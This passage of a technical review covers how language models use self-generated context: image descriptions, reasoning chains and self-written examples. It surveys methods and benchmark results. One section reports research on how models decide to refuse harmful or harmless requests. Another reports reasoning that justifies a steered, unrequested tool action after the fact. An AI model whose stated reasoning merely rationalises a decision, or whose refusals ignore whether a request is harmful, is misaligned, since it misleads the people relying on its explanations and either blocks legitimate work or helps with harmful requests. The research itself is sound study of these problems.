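Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CODE*, apply the same idea to self-generated context. The second pass replaces the image with the model's own description, which shows how the model would answer if it knew only the text. CODE subtracts that answer:

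$$z_{\text{CODE}} = z_{\text{image}} + s\,(z_{\text{image}} - z_{\text{text}}), \qquad s = 1 - D.$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two passes are. With $p$ and $q$ for their probabilities and $k$ set to 0.3,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \big(p(v)+q(v)\big)\log_2\big(|p(v)-q(v)|^k + 1\big).$$

The subtraction weakens as the passes diverge, so that a very different description can't dominate the result. CODE also uses $D$ to exclude unlikely tokens, keeping only tokens whose probability with the image is at least $D$ times that of the most likely token. This leaves more candidates when the two passes are similar.

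In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the question is which brand of yogurt is blueberry-flavoured. With the image, the model gives "Yoplait" a score of 15.34 and the correct answer, "Fage", 15.02. With the description alone, the scores are 15.27 and 13.02. Seeing the image raises the score for "Fage" much more, so the subtraction lifts "Fage" to 16.66 while "Yoplait" stays at about 15.4, and the model answers correctly. The subtraction works here because the description lacked the detail needed to answer the question.

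Subtraction is a poor choice when the description is right. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.55 given the image and 0.90 given the description alone. $D$ is 0.79, so the strength is 0.21, and subtracting changes the answer to no, with probability 0.55, even though both the image and the description support yes. If the description had instead given no a probability of 0.90, CODE would have kept the yes. On a yes/no question, CODE can change the direct answer only when the description agrees with that answer.

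### Results against the alternatives

Li and Zhang compared GEASS with VCD, CODE, answering directly, and always using the description. The POPE column gives the average accuracy over four models and three sets of images. The other columns give the percentage of all HallusionBench questions answered correctly.

| Method | POPE | HallusionBench, reasoning-trained Qwen | HallusionBench, InternVL3-8B |
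|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.1 | 61.19 | 66.71 |
| Description always used | 86.4 | 51.31 | 59.88 |
| VCD | 87.4 | 63.19 | 67.24 |
| CODE | 87.0 | Not run | Not run |
| GEASS | 88.1 | 64.77 | 68.87 |

On HallusionBench, GEASS scored 13.46 points higher than always using the description with the Qwen model, but mostly because always using the description scored worse than answering directly. The direct answer is a fairer baseline, and GEASS beat it by 3.58 points with Qwen and 2.16 with InternVL3-8B. The other two models have no HallusionBench results. On POPE, GEASS beat the direct answer in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

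Each set of POPE images has 9,000 questions, so a gain of one point is about 90 more correct answers. Half the questions are about objects that are present. GEASS found almost the same share of these objects as the direct answer did, so nearly all of its gain must come from correctly answering no when the object is absent. Its accuracy on those questions rose by about two points. This fits the fact that descriptions rarely mention absent objects.

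GEASS also did better than VCD in every comparison, but VCD is not a strong baseline. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that VCD mainly makes models answer yes more often. On one part of POPE, where the tested model answered yes too rarely, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered yes too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding an instruction to answer yes if possible gave gains similar to those from contrastive decoding.

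Yin and colleagues also explain why VCD looked better in its original tests, where the model picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. A model that gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% will say "yes" about once in eleven tries. VCD's cut-off removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model always says "no". Always choosing the most probable token would also produce "no" every time, without any subtraction.

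In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later looked for the intended mechanism inside the model and didn't find it. They took questions that a model had answered yes, some correctly and some wrongly. A useful correction would push the wrong answers further towards no than the correct ones. With VCD, a randomly chosen wrong yes got a stronger push than a randomly chosen correct one 52.3% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When they replaced the correction with random noise of similar size, the model's image descriptions contained no more false objects than before.

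These criticisms suggest two checks on GEASS. Li and Zhang used the most probable token for every method, so random sampling can't explain their gains. A general shift towards one answer is harder to rule out. Their models already answered "no" more often than "yes" on POPE, and with GEASS they did so slightly more while accuracy rose, so GEASS wasn't just correcting an imbalance. A useful control would change every low-confidence "yes" to "no" without using any description. If that did as well as GEASS, the descriptions would be adding nothing on POPE.

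Such a shift is a less likely explanation for the results on GD-Probe's paired scene and detail questions. GEASS scored 69.9% on scene questions, almost as high as always using the description, and 71.2% on detail questions, slightly higher than answering directly. Overall, it did about as well as using descriptions only for scene questions, without being given the question types.

Li and Zhang neither cite Causal-CoG nor include it as a baseline. Both methods improved POPE scores, but on different models, so the gains don't show which gate is better. A direct comparison would be easy, because Causal-CoG needs only one more kind of pass than GEASS, with the question and no image. Giving both gates the same single description would separate the effect of the decision rule from the benefit of Causal-CoG's many descriptions.

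### What each part contributes

Li and Zhang removed parts of GEASS one at a time in tests on the reasoning-trained Qwen model. The POPE figures here are F1 scores, which combine the share of present objects that the model finds with the share of its yes answers that are correct.

| Version | POPE (F1) | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 85.15 | 61.19 |
| Full GEASS | 86.68 | 64.77 |
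| No confidence gate | 85.43 | 64.13 |
| No entropy term | 86.02 | 60.84 |
| No penalty for conflict | 86.21 | 63.94 |
| Penalty not scaled by confidence | 86.34 | 62.71 |

The two main parts of GEASS, the confidence gate and the entropy term, matter on different benchmarks. Without the gate, GEASS loses most of its gain on POPE, where direct answers are usually confident and correct, but only 0.64 points on HallusionBench. Removing the entropy term hurts much more on HallusionBench, where GEASS then does slightly worse than answering directly.

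The penalty contributes less. Removing it lowers the score by about half a point on POPE and 0.83 points on HallusionBench. A penalty of the same size at every confidence level does worse on HallusionBench than no penalty, probably because it blocks too many corrections when the model is unsure.

An early version of the paper casts some doubt on that last comparison. Its formula doesn't scale the penalty by confidence, yet it reports the same scores, 86.68 and 64.77, that the current version attributes to the scaled penalty. It also lists the InternVL3 model tested on HallusionBench as having 3.8 billion parameters, while the current version lists 8 billion. These may be errors in the early text, but confirming which formula and model produced the scores would require an independent run.

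The defaults are also the best of the values reported on these same two benchmarks, which tends to make the gains look larger than they would be on new questions. Li and Zhang list eleven other settings, each changing one value. They ran seven on POPE and two of those on HallusionBench. They ran the other four, including a threshold of 0.7 and a penalty of 4, on neither. POPE scores vary little among the settings they ran, from 86.04 to 86.68. The same defaults also improved the other three models, which is better evidence that they aren't narrowly fitted to one model.

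In one of those settings, a threshold of 0.3, the gate on a two-option question never rises above 0.12, so a description can overturn an answer only when the model gave the two options nearly equal probability. GEASS still keeps more than half of its gain on both benchmarks, so much of its benefit probably comes from questions on which the model was almost guessing.

### Cost and limits

GEASS uses about 2.3 times as much computation as a direct answer, including one description and one extra pass. Methods that change the model's attention can use less. Li and Zhang list one at about 1.1 times and another at about 2 times, but these can't use the fastest implementations. With GEASS, the first question about an image may take more than 2.3 times as long as a direct answer, since the model has to write a whole description before giving a one-word answer.

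Li and Zhang acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to descriptions that contain confidently stated inventions. They worry that the penalty would block corrections the model should accept, and the empty mug example shows that it can also let an invention through. Li and Zhang suggest checking the objects in a description separately. They also note that a description can make a model more certain for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Copying is one likely reason. Adding a description to the reasoning-trained Qwen model's input raised the share of its three-word phrases that also appeared in the description from 12% to 42%.

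All the tests used short answers, for which GEASS makes one decision about one token. The formulas also work for longer text, with a new gate and weight at every token, but Li and Zhang haven't tested this. Confidence would be harder to interpret in longer text. For example, a model may give "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.4 each, and the gate would open even though the uncertainty is about which word to use, not what is in the picture.

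## Deciding whether to write, keep or cut a chain of reasoning

Written reasoning is also self-generated context, and it too can make a correct answer wrong. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, gave language models simple operations on letters, such as deciding whether a string is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards). Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without thinking first, judged 400 English and 400 random strings. Its accuracy depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained:

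| Examples in the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The reported statistics imply that, with four examples in the prompt, thinking made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected only 2. In all 55 cases, the model no longer recognised a palindrome. A gate that always chose correctly whether to think would therefore answer only 2 more of the 800 questions correctly than never thinking, so a developer could switch thinking off. But thinking helped when there were no examples, so the right policy can differ even within one task.

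Switching modes also changes the prompt format, so the reasoning text may not cause the whole difference. Another model, Gemma4-31B, scored about the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks.

A developer can decide whether the model reasons at all, cut steps from its finished reasoning, or rely on the model to abandon bad reasoning by itself.

### Predicting the need for reasoning from attention

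In *Attention Maps Know When to Think*, Cho, Jun and colleagues (2026) decide before the model writes anything whether it should write a chain of reasoning. The task is to find the object in an image that a question describes indirectly, such as the part of a shoe that gives it an "elevated style". The vision-language model gives a location, and a second model draws the object's outline. The score is the area that the drawn and correct outlines share, divided by the total area they cover.

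The method, called DA-CoT, measures the attention that a special start token gives to each part of the image and calculates the entropy of these shares, which is low when the model concentrates on one region and high when its attention is spread out. DA-CoT averages the entropy over three layers. If the average reaches a threshold, the model is prompted to reason step by step. Otherwise, it answers directly.

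Cho and colleagues choose the layers and the threshold by running the model once on 1,000 images with questions, without using the correct answers. They take the three layers where entropy varies most, sort the images by average entropy, and set the threshold at the second sharp bend in the resulting curve. This procedure doesn't measure whether reasoning helps, so the rule assumes that reasoning will help when attention is spread out.

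Cho and colleagues tested that assumption separately by running the model with and without reasoning on images they hadn't used to set the threshold. Reasoning tended to lower the score where entropy was low and raise it where entropy was high. Given one image that reasoning helped and one that it harmed, the helped image had the higher entropy 87% of the time. Large objects also spread the model's attention, but the relation was almost as strong after the researchers controlled for object size. This is good evidence that the signal predicts benefit on this task. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the test images:

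| Policy | Questions with reasoning | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 0% | 58.0 | 3.2 |
| Always reason | 100% | 60.7 | 9.9 |
| DA-CoT's rule | 35% | 64.0 | 4.4 |

The rule did better than both fixed policies and took less than half as long as always reasoning. Cho and colleagues also examined 165 cases in which reasoning had changed a correct location to a wrong one. In about half, the model switched to the wrong object while working out where things were. In another 14.5%, the main fault was an incomplete or badly formatted answer, or something else that fit none of the other categories.

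With the same layers and threshold, the full DA-CoT method also beat both fixed policies on two other benchmarks. Always reasoning raised accuracy from 37.8% to 44.3% on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, but lowered it from 58.0% to 55.3% on MMVP, a test of fine visual detail. DA-CoT reached 45.6% and 59.3%, about 1.3 points above the better fixed policy on each.

The rule can fail when the model concentrates on the wrong region. Its entropy is then low, so it answers directly and incorrectly. When Cho and colleagues forced the model to reason in such cases, it still answered incorrectly, so skipping the reasoning did not reduce accuracy there.

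### Training a model to choose

Training can teach a model to decide for itself whether to write a chain of reasoning. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) began by testing a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 500 competition math problems at five levels of difficulty. The model attempted each problem 16 times with thinking and 16 times without. Accuracy was about the same on the three easiest levels, and slightly higher without thinking on the easiest one. Thinking clearly improved accuracy only on the harder problems.

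A "direct" answer here still includes a short written solution, so the comparison is between a solution preceded by long exploratory reasoning and a solution alone.

AdaptThink rewards the model for correct answers and adds a small bonus, $\delta$, for answering directly. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $D$ be 1 for a direct answer and 0 for one with thinking, and let $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model's average accuracy on the same problem. The training signal for one attempt is

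$$A = \delta D + R - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}.$$

Averaged over many attempts, this favours direct answers on a problem only if

$$\bar{R}_{\text{direct}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{think}} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{R}_{\text{direct}} + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose the bonus for answering directly is 0.05, and both the original model and the one in training solve a problem 90% of the time with thinking. If direct answers are right 87% of the time, training favours them, because 0.87 plus the bonus is 0.92, which is greater than 0.90. If they are right only 60% of the time, training favours thinking. The original model almost never answers directly, so the method starts half of the training attempts in each mode to produce direct answers for comparison.

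AdaptThink cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response length by 53% across three sets of mathematics problems and raised its accuracy by 2.4 points. Making the original model answer directly every time lowered accuracy by 12.7 points. But AdaptThink's training also changes how well the model solves problems with and without a chain of reasoning, so the 2.4-point gain doesn't measure only how well the model chooses between the two.

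Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, use a slightly different reward: 1 for a correct short answer, $1-\gamma$ for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer. If the short answer is right with probability $p_s$ and the long one with probability $p_l$, their expected rewards are $2p_s - 1$ and $(2-\gamma)p_l - 1$. The short answer therefore has the higher expected reward when

$$p_s > \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)p_l.$$

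With a $\gamma$ of 0.2, for example, short answers need to be more than 90% as accurate as long ones. The allowed loss of accuracy shrinks as problems get harder, whereas in AdaptThink it is a fixed number of points.

Thinkless makes its choice with the first token, which marks the answer as short or long. This caused a problem in training, because one token has little weight in a response of thousands, and the model could settle into a single mode before it had tried both properly. Fang and colleagues solved this by weighting the first token separately from the rest. They compared the trained model with the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model they started from:

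| Benchmark | Questions with long reasoning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.3% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 |
| Minerva Algebra | 25.9% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 |
| MATH-500 | 51.6% | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad level) | 100% | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 |

Thinkless saved a lot of computation but lost accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, including more than four points on MATH-500. On AIME, its responses were 61% shorter even though it used long reasoning for every question, so the saving must have come from writing shorter reasoning rather than skipping it.

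AdaptThink and Thinkless test the effect of reasoning during training, when the correct answers are known. Once deployed, the model only predicts from the question whether reasoning is worth writing. DA-CoT also relies on a prediction once deployed, and it compared results with and without reasoning only to check its rule. Unlike Causal-CoG and GEASS, none of the three compares two answers to the user's question.

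Reasoning doesn't help with every hard problem, so predicting difficulty isn't enough to decide when to use it. If a model never solves a problem, with or without thinking, AdaptThink's training favours a direct answer, because thinking doesn't improve accuracy and the direct answer earns a bonus. Using more reasoning whenever a question looks hard would waste computation on such problems.

A reward can also apply to the reasoning itself, and it doesn't always need a question with a marked answer. In ordinary text, the next words are already known. If $c$ is the text so far, $T$ is a thought that the model writes at that point, and $x$ is the actual continuation, the reward for the thought can be

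$$r = \log p(x \mid c, T) - \log p(x \mid c).$$

If the thought raises the probability of the next word from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. Unlike a divergence, the reward distinguishes helpful thoughts from harmful ones, because training supplies the correct next word, $x$. A gate can't calculate the reward when the model is in use, because the model is still trying to find the correct word.

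### Decisions made before the reasoning starts

After a model has written its reasoning, a developer may want to know whether that reasoning affected the outcome. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied how four open models decide whether to refuse a request. The researchers gave each model 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, ran each request 32 times with thinking and 32 times without, and compared the majority outcomes.

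Thinking left the outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. With thinking, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused both more often. Thinking therefore changed the models' general willingness to comply but did not make them better at telling the two types apart.

Most of the thinking also came after the outcome was nearly certain. Ri and colleagues cut the thinking off at 20% of its length and had the model write eight final responses from that point. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of responses that refuse, so an even split scores 1. The average was below 0.2, and a split of 95% to 5% would score 0.19. The thinking often switched between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying, but about 74% of these switches came when at least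 95% of the model's possible responses already had the same outcome.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies how two small models decide whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could predict the decision before they had written any reasoning. This early prediction matched the classifier's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

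Being able to predict a decision early doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. Some decisions still change during the reasoning, and an easy decision is predictable even if the reasoning works. To test whether the activations cause the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed them, pushing them towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Pushing the activations in an unrelated direction reversed none.

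When a change to the model's activations changed its decision, its reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked a model whose only tool set the volume to play the song "Baby Shark". Normally, the model replied that it couldn't play music. After the change, its reasoning was that the volume tool must be what the user wanted, and it set the volume to 100. Fluent reasoning for a decision is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning produced it. A better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

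### The effect of a single step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply this test to each step in a chain of reasoning. They slightly change the numbers in the step, ask the model for its final answer straight away, and measure how much the probability of its original answer falls.

One such test can miss a step that matters. If the earlier steps already determine the answer, the model can ignore an error in the current one. The researchers therefore repeat the test after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning, $c$ the earlier steps and $s$ the step being tested, with a tilde marking an altered version. The two effects are

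$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{intact}} &= p(y^* \mid c, s) - p(y^* \mid c, \tilde{s}), \\
E_{\text{altered}} &= p(y^* \mid \tilde{c}, s) - p(y^* \mid \tilde{c}, \tilde{s}).
\end{aligned}$$

$E_{\text{intact}}$ measures whether the answer needs the step when everything before it is in order. $E_{\text{altered}}$ measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps contain errors. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of their sizes:

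$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|E_{\text{intact}}| + |E_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

For example, suppose a step repeats a calculation that the model has already done correctly. If the earlier steps are intact, altering this step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97. If the earlier steps are altered, altering this step lowers it from 0.70 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.01 and 0.60, which is 0.305, whereas the first test alone would have made the step look almost useless.

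Many steps score close to zero on both tests. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

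Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning largely preserved its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it, so the score identifies text the model can do without. Applying the score to each question takes too much computation, because the reasoning must be written first and every step then needs four probabilities. The researchers instead trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. On new problems from the same set, its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but these figures give one third.

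A wrong step can get a high score. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and carries the mistake through to its final answer. Changing 54 to 55 would make that answer much less probable, so the step gets a high score. The formula discards the sign of each effect because the researchers want to know how much the model uses a step, whether or not it helps. Keeping the sign wouldn't identify the mistake, since $y^*$ is the model's own answer and may be wrong.

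A step with no effect, however, may be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the model simplifies an expression to $\cot x$ and then checks the result by working through it again. The check is correct but decorative, so cutting it would save some tokens and should not change the answer.

A step that has no effect on the model's answer may still be worth keeping, because it can contain a correction the model didn't use. The researchers found cases in which errors in earlier steps misled the model even though a later check was correct. When they changed the model's activations to make it use the check, they recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

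The score can also undervalue some useful steps. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the test misses any benefit that comes through later steps. For example, deciding to factor an expression may not help the model answer until it has done the algebra. Altering numbers is also a poor test of a step that contains few of them.

### Whether the correct answer needs a step

In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the model rewrite everything after the changed step, so the test includes the change's effects through later steps. They also judge the result against the correct answer, $y$, instead of the model's own final answer.

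Let $A_S$ be the answer that the model gives with a chain of reasoning $S$, and $A_0$ its answer with no reasoning or with bad reasoning. $S'$ is the same chain with one step replaced and the later steps rewritten. The paper defines the probabilities of sufficiency (PS), necessity (PN), and both together (PNS), which in this notation are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PS} &= P(A_S = y \mid A_0 \neq y), \\
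\mathrm{PN} &= P(A_{S'} \neq y \mid A_S = y), \\
\mathrm{PNS} &= P(A_S = y \text{ and } A_{S'} \neq y).
\end{aligned}$$

PS is the chance that the chain leads the model to a correct answer on a question it would otherwise get wrong. PN is the chance that replacing the step makes a correct answer wrong.

In practice, Yu and colleagues count a chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. They then replace one step, have a model complete the chain $k$ times, and use another model to score each completed chain $S'_i$ for validity. If the score $V(S'_i)$ is 1 for a valid chain and 0 for an invalid one, the estimate is

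$$\mathrm{PNS} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(S'_i).$$

The method keeps the step if this number is above a threshold and cuts it otherwise. The new steps must differ from the old ones in meaning, not just in wording.

One of the paper's problems is to compute 99² + 99 + 1 mentally. Suppose a model rewrites 99² + 99 as 99 × 100, gets 9,900, adds 1, and then checks the total by working out 99² separately. If all ten chains without the check are valid, the check has a PNS of 0 and the method cuts it. If only three of the ten chains without the first step are valid, that step has a PNS of 0.7, so the method keeps it when the threshold is 0.5.

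The result depends on how capable the rewriting model is. A strong model might calculate 9,801 + 99 + 1 just as reliably, which would make the first step look unnecessary too. A step is necessary in this sense if the model can't easily find another route to the answer, even if one exists.

The cuts were large on easier problems. When one model wrote the reasoning and another rewrote it, the average length fell from 356 words to 59 on school mathematics and from 743 to 201 on MATH-500. On AIME competition problems, when one model did both jobs, the average length fell only from 531 to 523, which suggests that almost every step was needed.

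Accuracy also rose, for example from 87.6% to 94.3% on MATH-500. But the published procedure shortens only chains that already lead to the correct answer, so cutting steps can't explain why more answers became correct. The procedure also uses the correct answers throughout. These figures are therefore poor evidence that cutting steps would improve accuracy on new questions.

This test comes closer than TTS to measuring benefit, but only because it uses the correct answer. A deployed gate, without that answer, could make the same replacements and count how often the final answer changed. That would again measure influence, so a step that consistently led to a wrong answer would look necessary. Yu and colleagues use the method to shorten reasoning for training and for use as worked examples.

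### Whether a model can recover from bad reasoning

A gate for reasoning would be less necessary if models reliably noticed and corrected their own bad reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions in mathematics, science and programming.

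The researchers used four kinds of bad reasoning. The first was rambling without content. The second was a solution to an unrelated question, such as one about photosynthesis when the problem was about a polynomial. The third was a solution to a slightly different question, such as finding the polynomial's value at 6 instead of 8. The fourth was an attempt at the right question that contained mistakes and ended in a wrong answer.

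In the recognition test, the model saw the question and a passage and had to judge whether the passage was helpful. In the recovery test, the researchers placed the same passage at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue thinking from there. A model that could discard the passage would have done about as well as it did without one.

The models recognised most of the bad passages well, and the larger models recognised unrelated passages almost perfectly. They had much more trouble recognising passages that attempted the right question but contained mistakes. They were far worse at recovering from bad passages than at recognising them. All four kinds of passage lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level.

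Larger models weren't better at recovering. When the inserted text was the first tenth of an unrelated passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of models showed a similar pattern. Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these passages and found that it had carried on with the unrelated topic in 28 of them. In 29 of the 30, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but it checked details of the unrelated problem without noticing that it was solving the wrong one. Phrases such as "wait" in a model's reasoning are therefore poor evidence of a useful check.

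An instruction to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for the passages with mistakes and the full passages about a slightly different question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy on these two kinds of passage.

The gap between recognition and recovery is partly due to the design of the test. The recognition prompt specified what kind of fault to look for, such as whether the passage solved a different question, but the recovery prompt didn't. The inserted passages also came from other runs and often from other models. A model may rarely start writing about photosynthesis in the middle of an algebra problem, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often bad reasoning leads to wrong answers in ordinary use. The mistaken passages are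 more realistic, and the models struggled both to recognise them and to recover from them.

The results still support removing reasoning that fails a separate check instead of leaving it in place and asking the model to be careful. Kawada and Kellis's results supported doing the same with proposed answers.

DA-CoT provides a small test of starting again. When its first attempt produces an incomplete answer or one without a location, the system discards it and switches modes, from reasoning to answering directly or the reverse. On the test images, this produced a usable answer in 97.2% of such cases and a correct one in 22.2%. Retrying in the same mode, with some randomness added, produced a correct answer at most 2.8% of the time. The percentages suggest that there were only 36 of these images, so the difference is about eight correct answers versus at most one. The system also doesn't detect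 wrong answers that are well formed.

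## Choosing which examples and memories to carry forward

A description or a chain of reasoning is usually used for only one question, and a gate has to accept or reject it without access to the correct answer. Worked examples and stored notes can be reused, so a developer can test them on several questions with known answers and keep those that improve the model's answers. This works only if the text affects answers to later questions in the same way as it did in the test, which is more likely for a method of solving problems than for a fact about one person.

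The worked examples in this section are self-generated context because the model writes them for its own later use, but the memories are mostly records of what people said in conversations, which some systems have a model reword. Comparing answers with and without the text works for both, but the two kinds of text have different faults. A model's own example can contain faulty reasoning, while an accurate record of what a user said can be out of date or irrelevant.

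### Testing a worked example on similar problems

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (2023) was an early test of examples that models write for themselves, which may be wrong. On school mathematics, smaller models did better with solved examples from an existing dataset than with their own.

The usual way to choose examples is to have the model solve training problems with known answers and keep its reasoning whenever the final answer is right. This can also keep wrong methods that happen to give the right answer. Suppose there are two boxes with two pencils in each, and the model adds the number of boxes to the number of pencils per box. It gets 4, which is correct, but a model that copies this method will add in other problems where it should multiply.

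ECI2D, the method in *From Observation to Intervention*, tries each piece of reasoning on other problems:

1. The model solves a training problem in words and writes the same method as a short Python program. The example goes forward only if the answer is correct.
2. A text search finds similar training problems, and a model picks three with the same logical structure.
3. A model puts the details of each of these problems into the program without changing its logic.
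4. The computer runs the three adapted programs and compares their results with the known answers.

Let $N$ be the number of similar problems, $\hat{y}_j$ the program's result on problem $j$, and $y_j$ the correct answer. The method keeps the example if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j] \ge \delta,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, $N$ is 3 and $\delta$ is 1, so the program has to be right all three times. For three boxes of five pencils, the faulty pencil program would give 3 + 5 = 8 instead of 15, and the method would discard it.

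For each new question, the system looks up the most similar examples it has kept, eight for mathematics and three for logic, and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and programs. The model then answers in words, without running any code.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning in every row. GSM-Symbolic-P2 contains harder variants of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with extra clauses. To answer the DROP questions, the model must count, sort or date things in a passage. In Date Understanding, it must work out dates from descriptions such as "yesterday". The DROP figures are F1 scores, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

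| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic-P2 | DROP | Date Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.95 | 29.76 | 74.94 | 70.80 |
| Human-written | 79.00 | 32.04 | 76.47 | 73.20 |
| Model's own, usual filter | 81.88 | 36.92 | 74.99 | 53.60 |
| Model's own, usual filter, with programs | 73.41 | 36.84 | 78.01 | 57.60 |
| Model's own, ECI2D | 82.11 | 37.72 | 80.87 | 62.80 |

ECI2D kept an example for 52% of the mathematics training problems and 27% of the logic ones, compared with 86% and 63% for the usual filter. When the researchers randomly cut the usual filter's pool to the size of ECI2D's, scores fell on all three benchmarks they tried, so having fewer examples doesn't explain ECI2D's higher scores.

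The 0.23-point gain on GSM8K is no larger than the variation between reruns with different random seeds. The 5.88-point gain on DROP is much larger, but the usual filter scores 78.01 when its examples also have programs, so about half of the gain comes from adding a program to each example. A newer model, Qwen3-8B, gained more on GSM8K, scoring 94.54% with ECI2D compared with 89.95% with the usual filter.

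### When valid examples still do harm

The model's own examples lowered accuracy on Date Understanding from 70.8% to 53.6%. Filtering recovered about half of the loss, but the model still did better with no examples. The examples came from DROP, whose passages are mostly about historical events, while the new questions required explicit date calculations. ECI2D's trial problems also came from DROP, so an example could pass every trial and still be unsuitable for these questions.

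The same thing happened to Qwen2.5-7B on Ruin Names, a test that asks for the funniest small change to the name of an artist or film. The model scored 53.6% with no examples, 43.6% with its own examples about common sense, and 47.2% after those examples were filtered. But on Date Understanding, it did slightly better with filtered examples (78.0%) than with none (75.2%). The harm therefore depends on the model as well as the task. A developer should test the system with and without examples on a sample of the questions it will face.

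ECI2D's trials test whether a method is valid, not whether reading it helps, because Python executes the program without involving the model that will later read the example. A model could also guess an answer and then write a sound method to justify it, and the method would still pass. The test therefore can't establish that the reasoning produced the answer, although the researchers describe it as a way to find such reasoning. Establishing that requires step-level tests that alter the reasoning itself. A sound method is enough for an example that will be used for another question.

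Unsound methods can also pass. A shortcut passes if it happens to work on all three similar problems, and faulty reasoning passes if the model silently corrects it while turning it into a program.

Adding more trials doesn't solve this. Raising $N$ from 3 to 8 cut Llama's pool of mathematics examples from 3,913 to 1,387, and raising it from 3 to 5 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic-P2 from 65.28% to 56.32%. The researchers attribute this to the search running out of close matches, so that sound examples fail on problems that need a slightly different method.

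### Writing an example or rereading it

An example may help the model more while it is writing it than when it reads it later. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, compared the two. In one condition, the model made up a related problem, solved it and then solved the test question, all in one response. In another, the prompt contained a finished example that the model had written earlier. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-4o on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

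| Condition | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 49.89 | 33.33 |
| Read an example | 50.49 | 32.65 |
| Read the examples from the writing condition | 52.16 | 33.68 |
| Copy out an example, then solve | Not reported | 35.93 |
| Write an example, then solve | 54.59 | 37.86 |

In the third row, reading examples helped the model less than writing them, even though the examples were identical. This rules out the explanation that the model writes better examples when it is about to use them.

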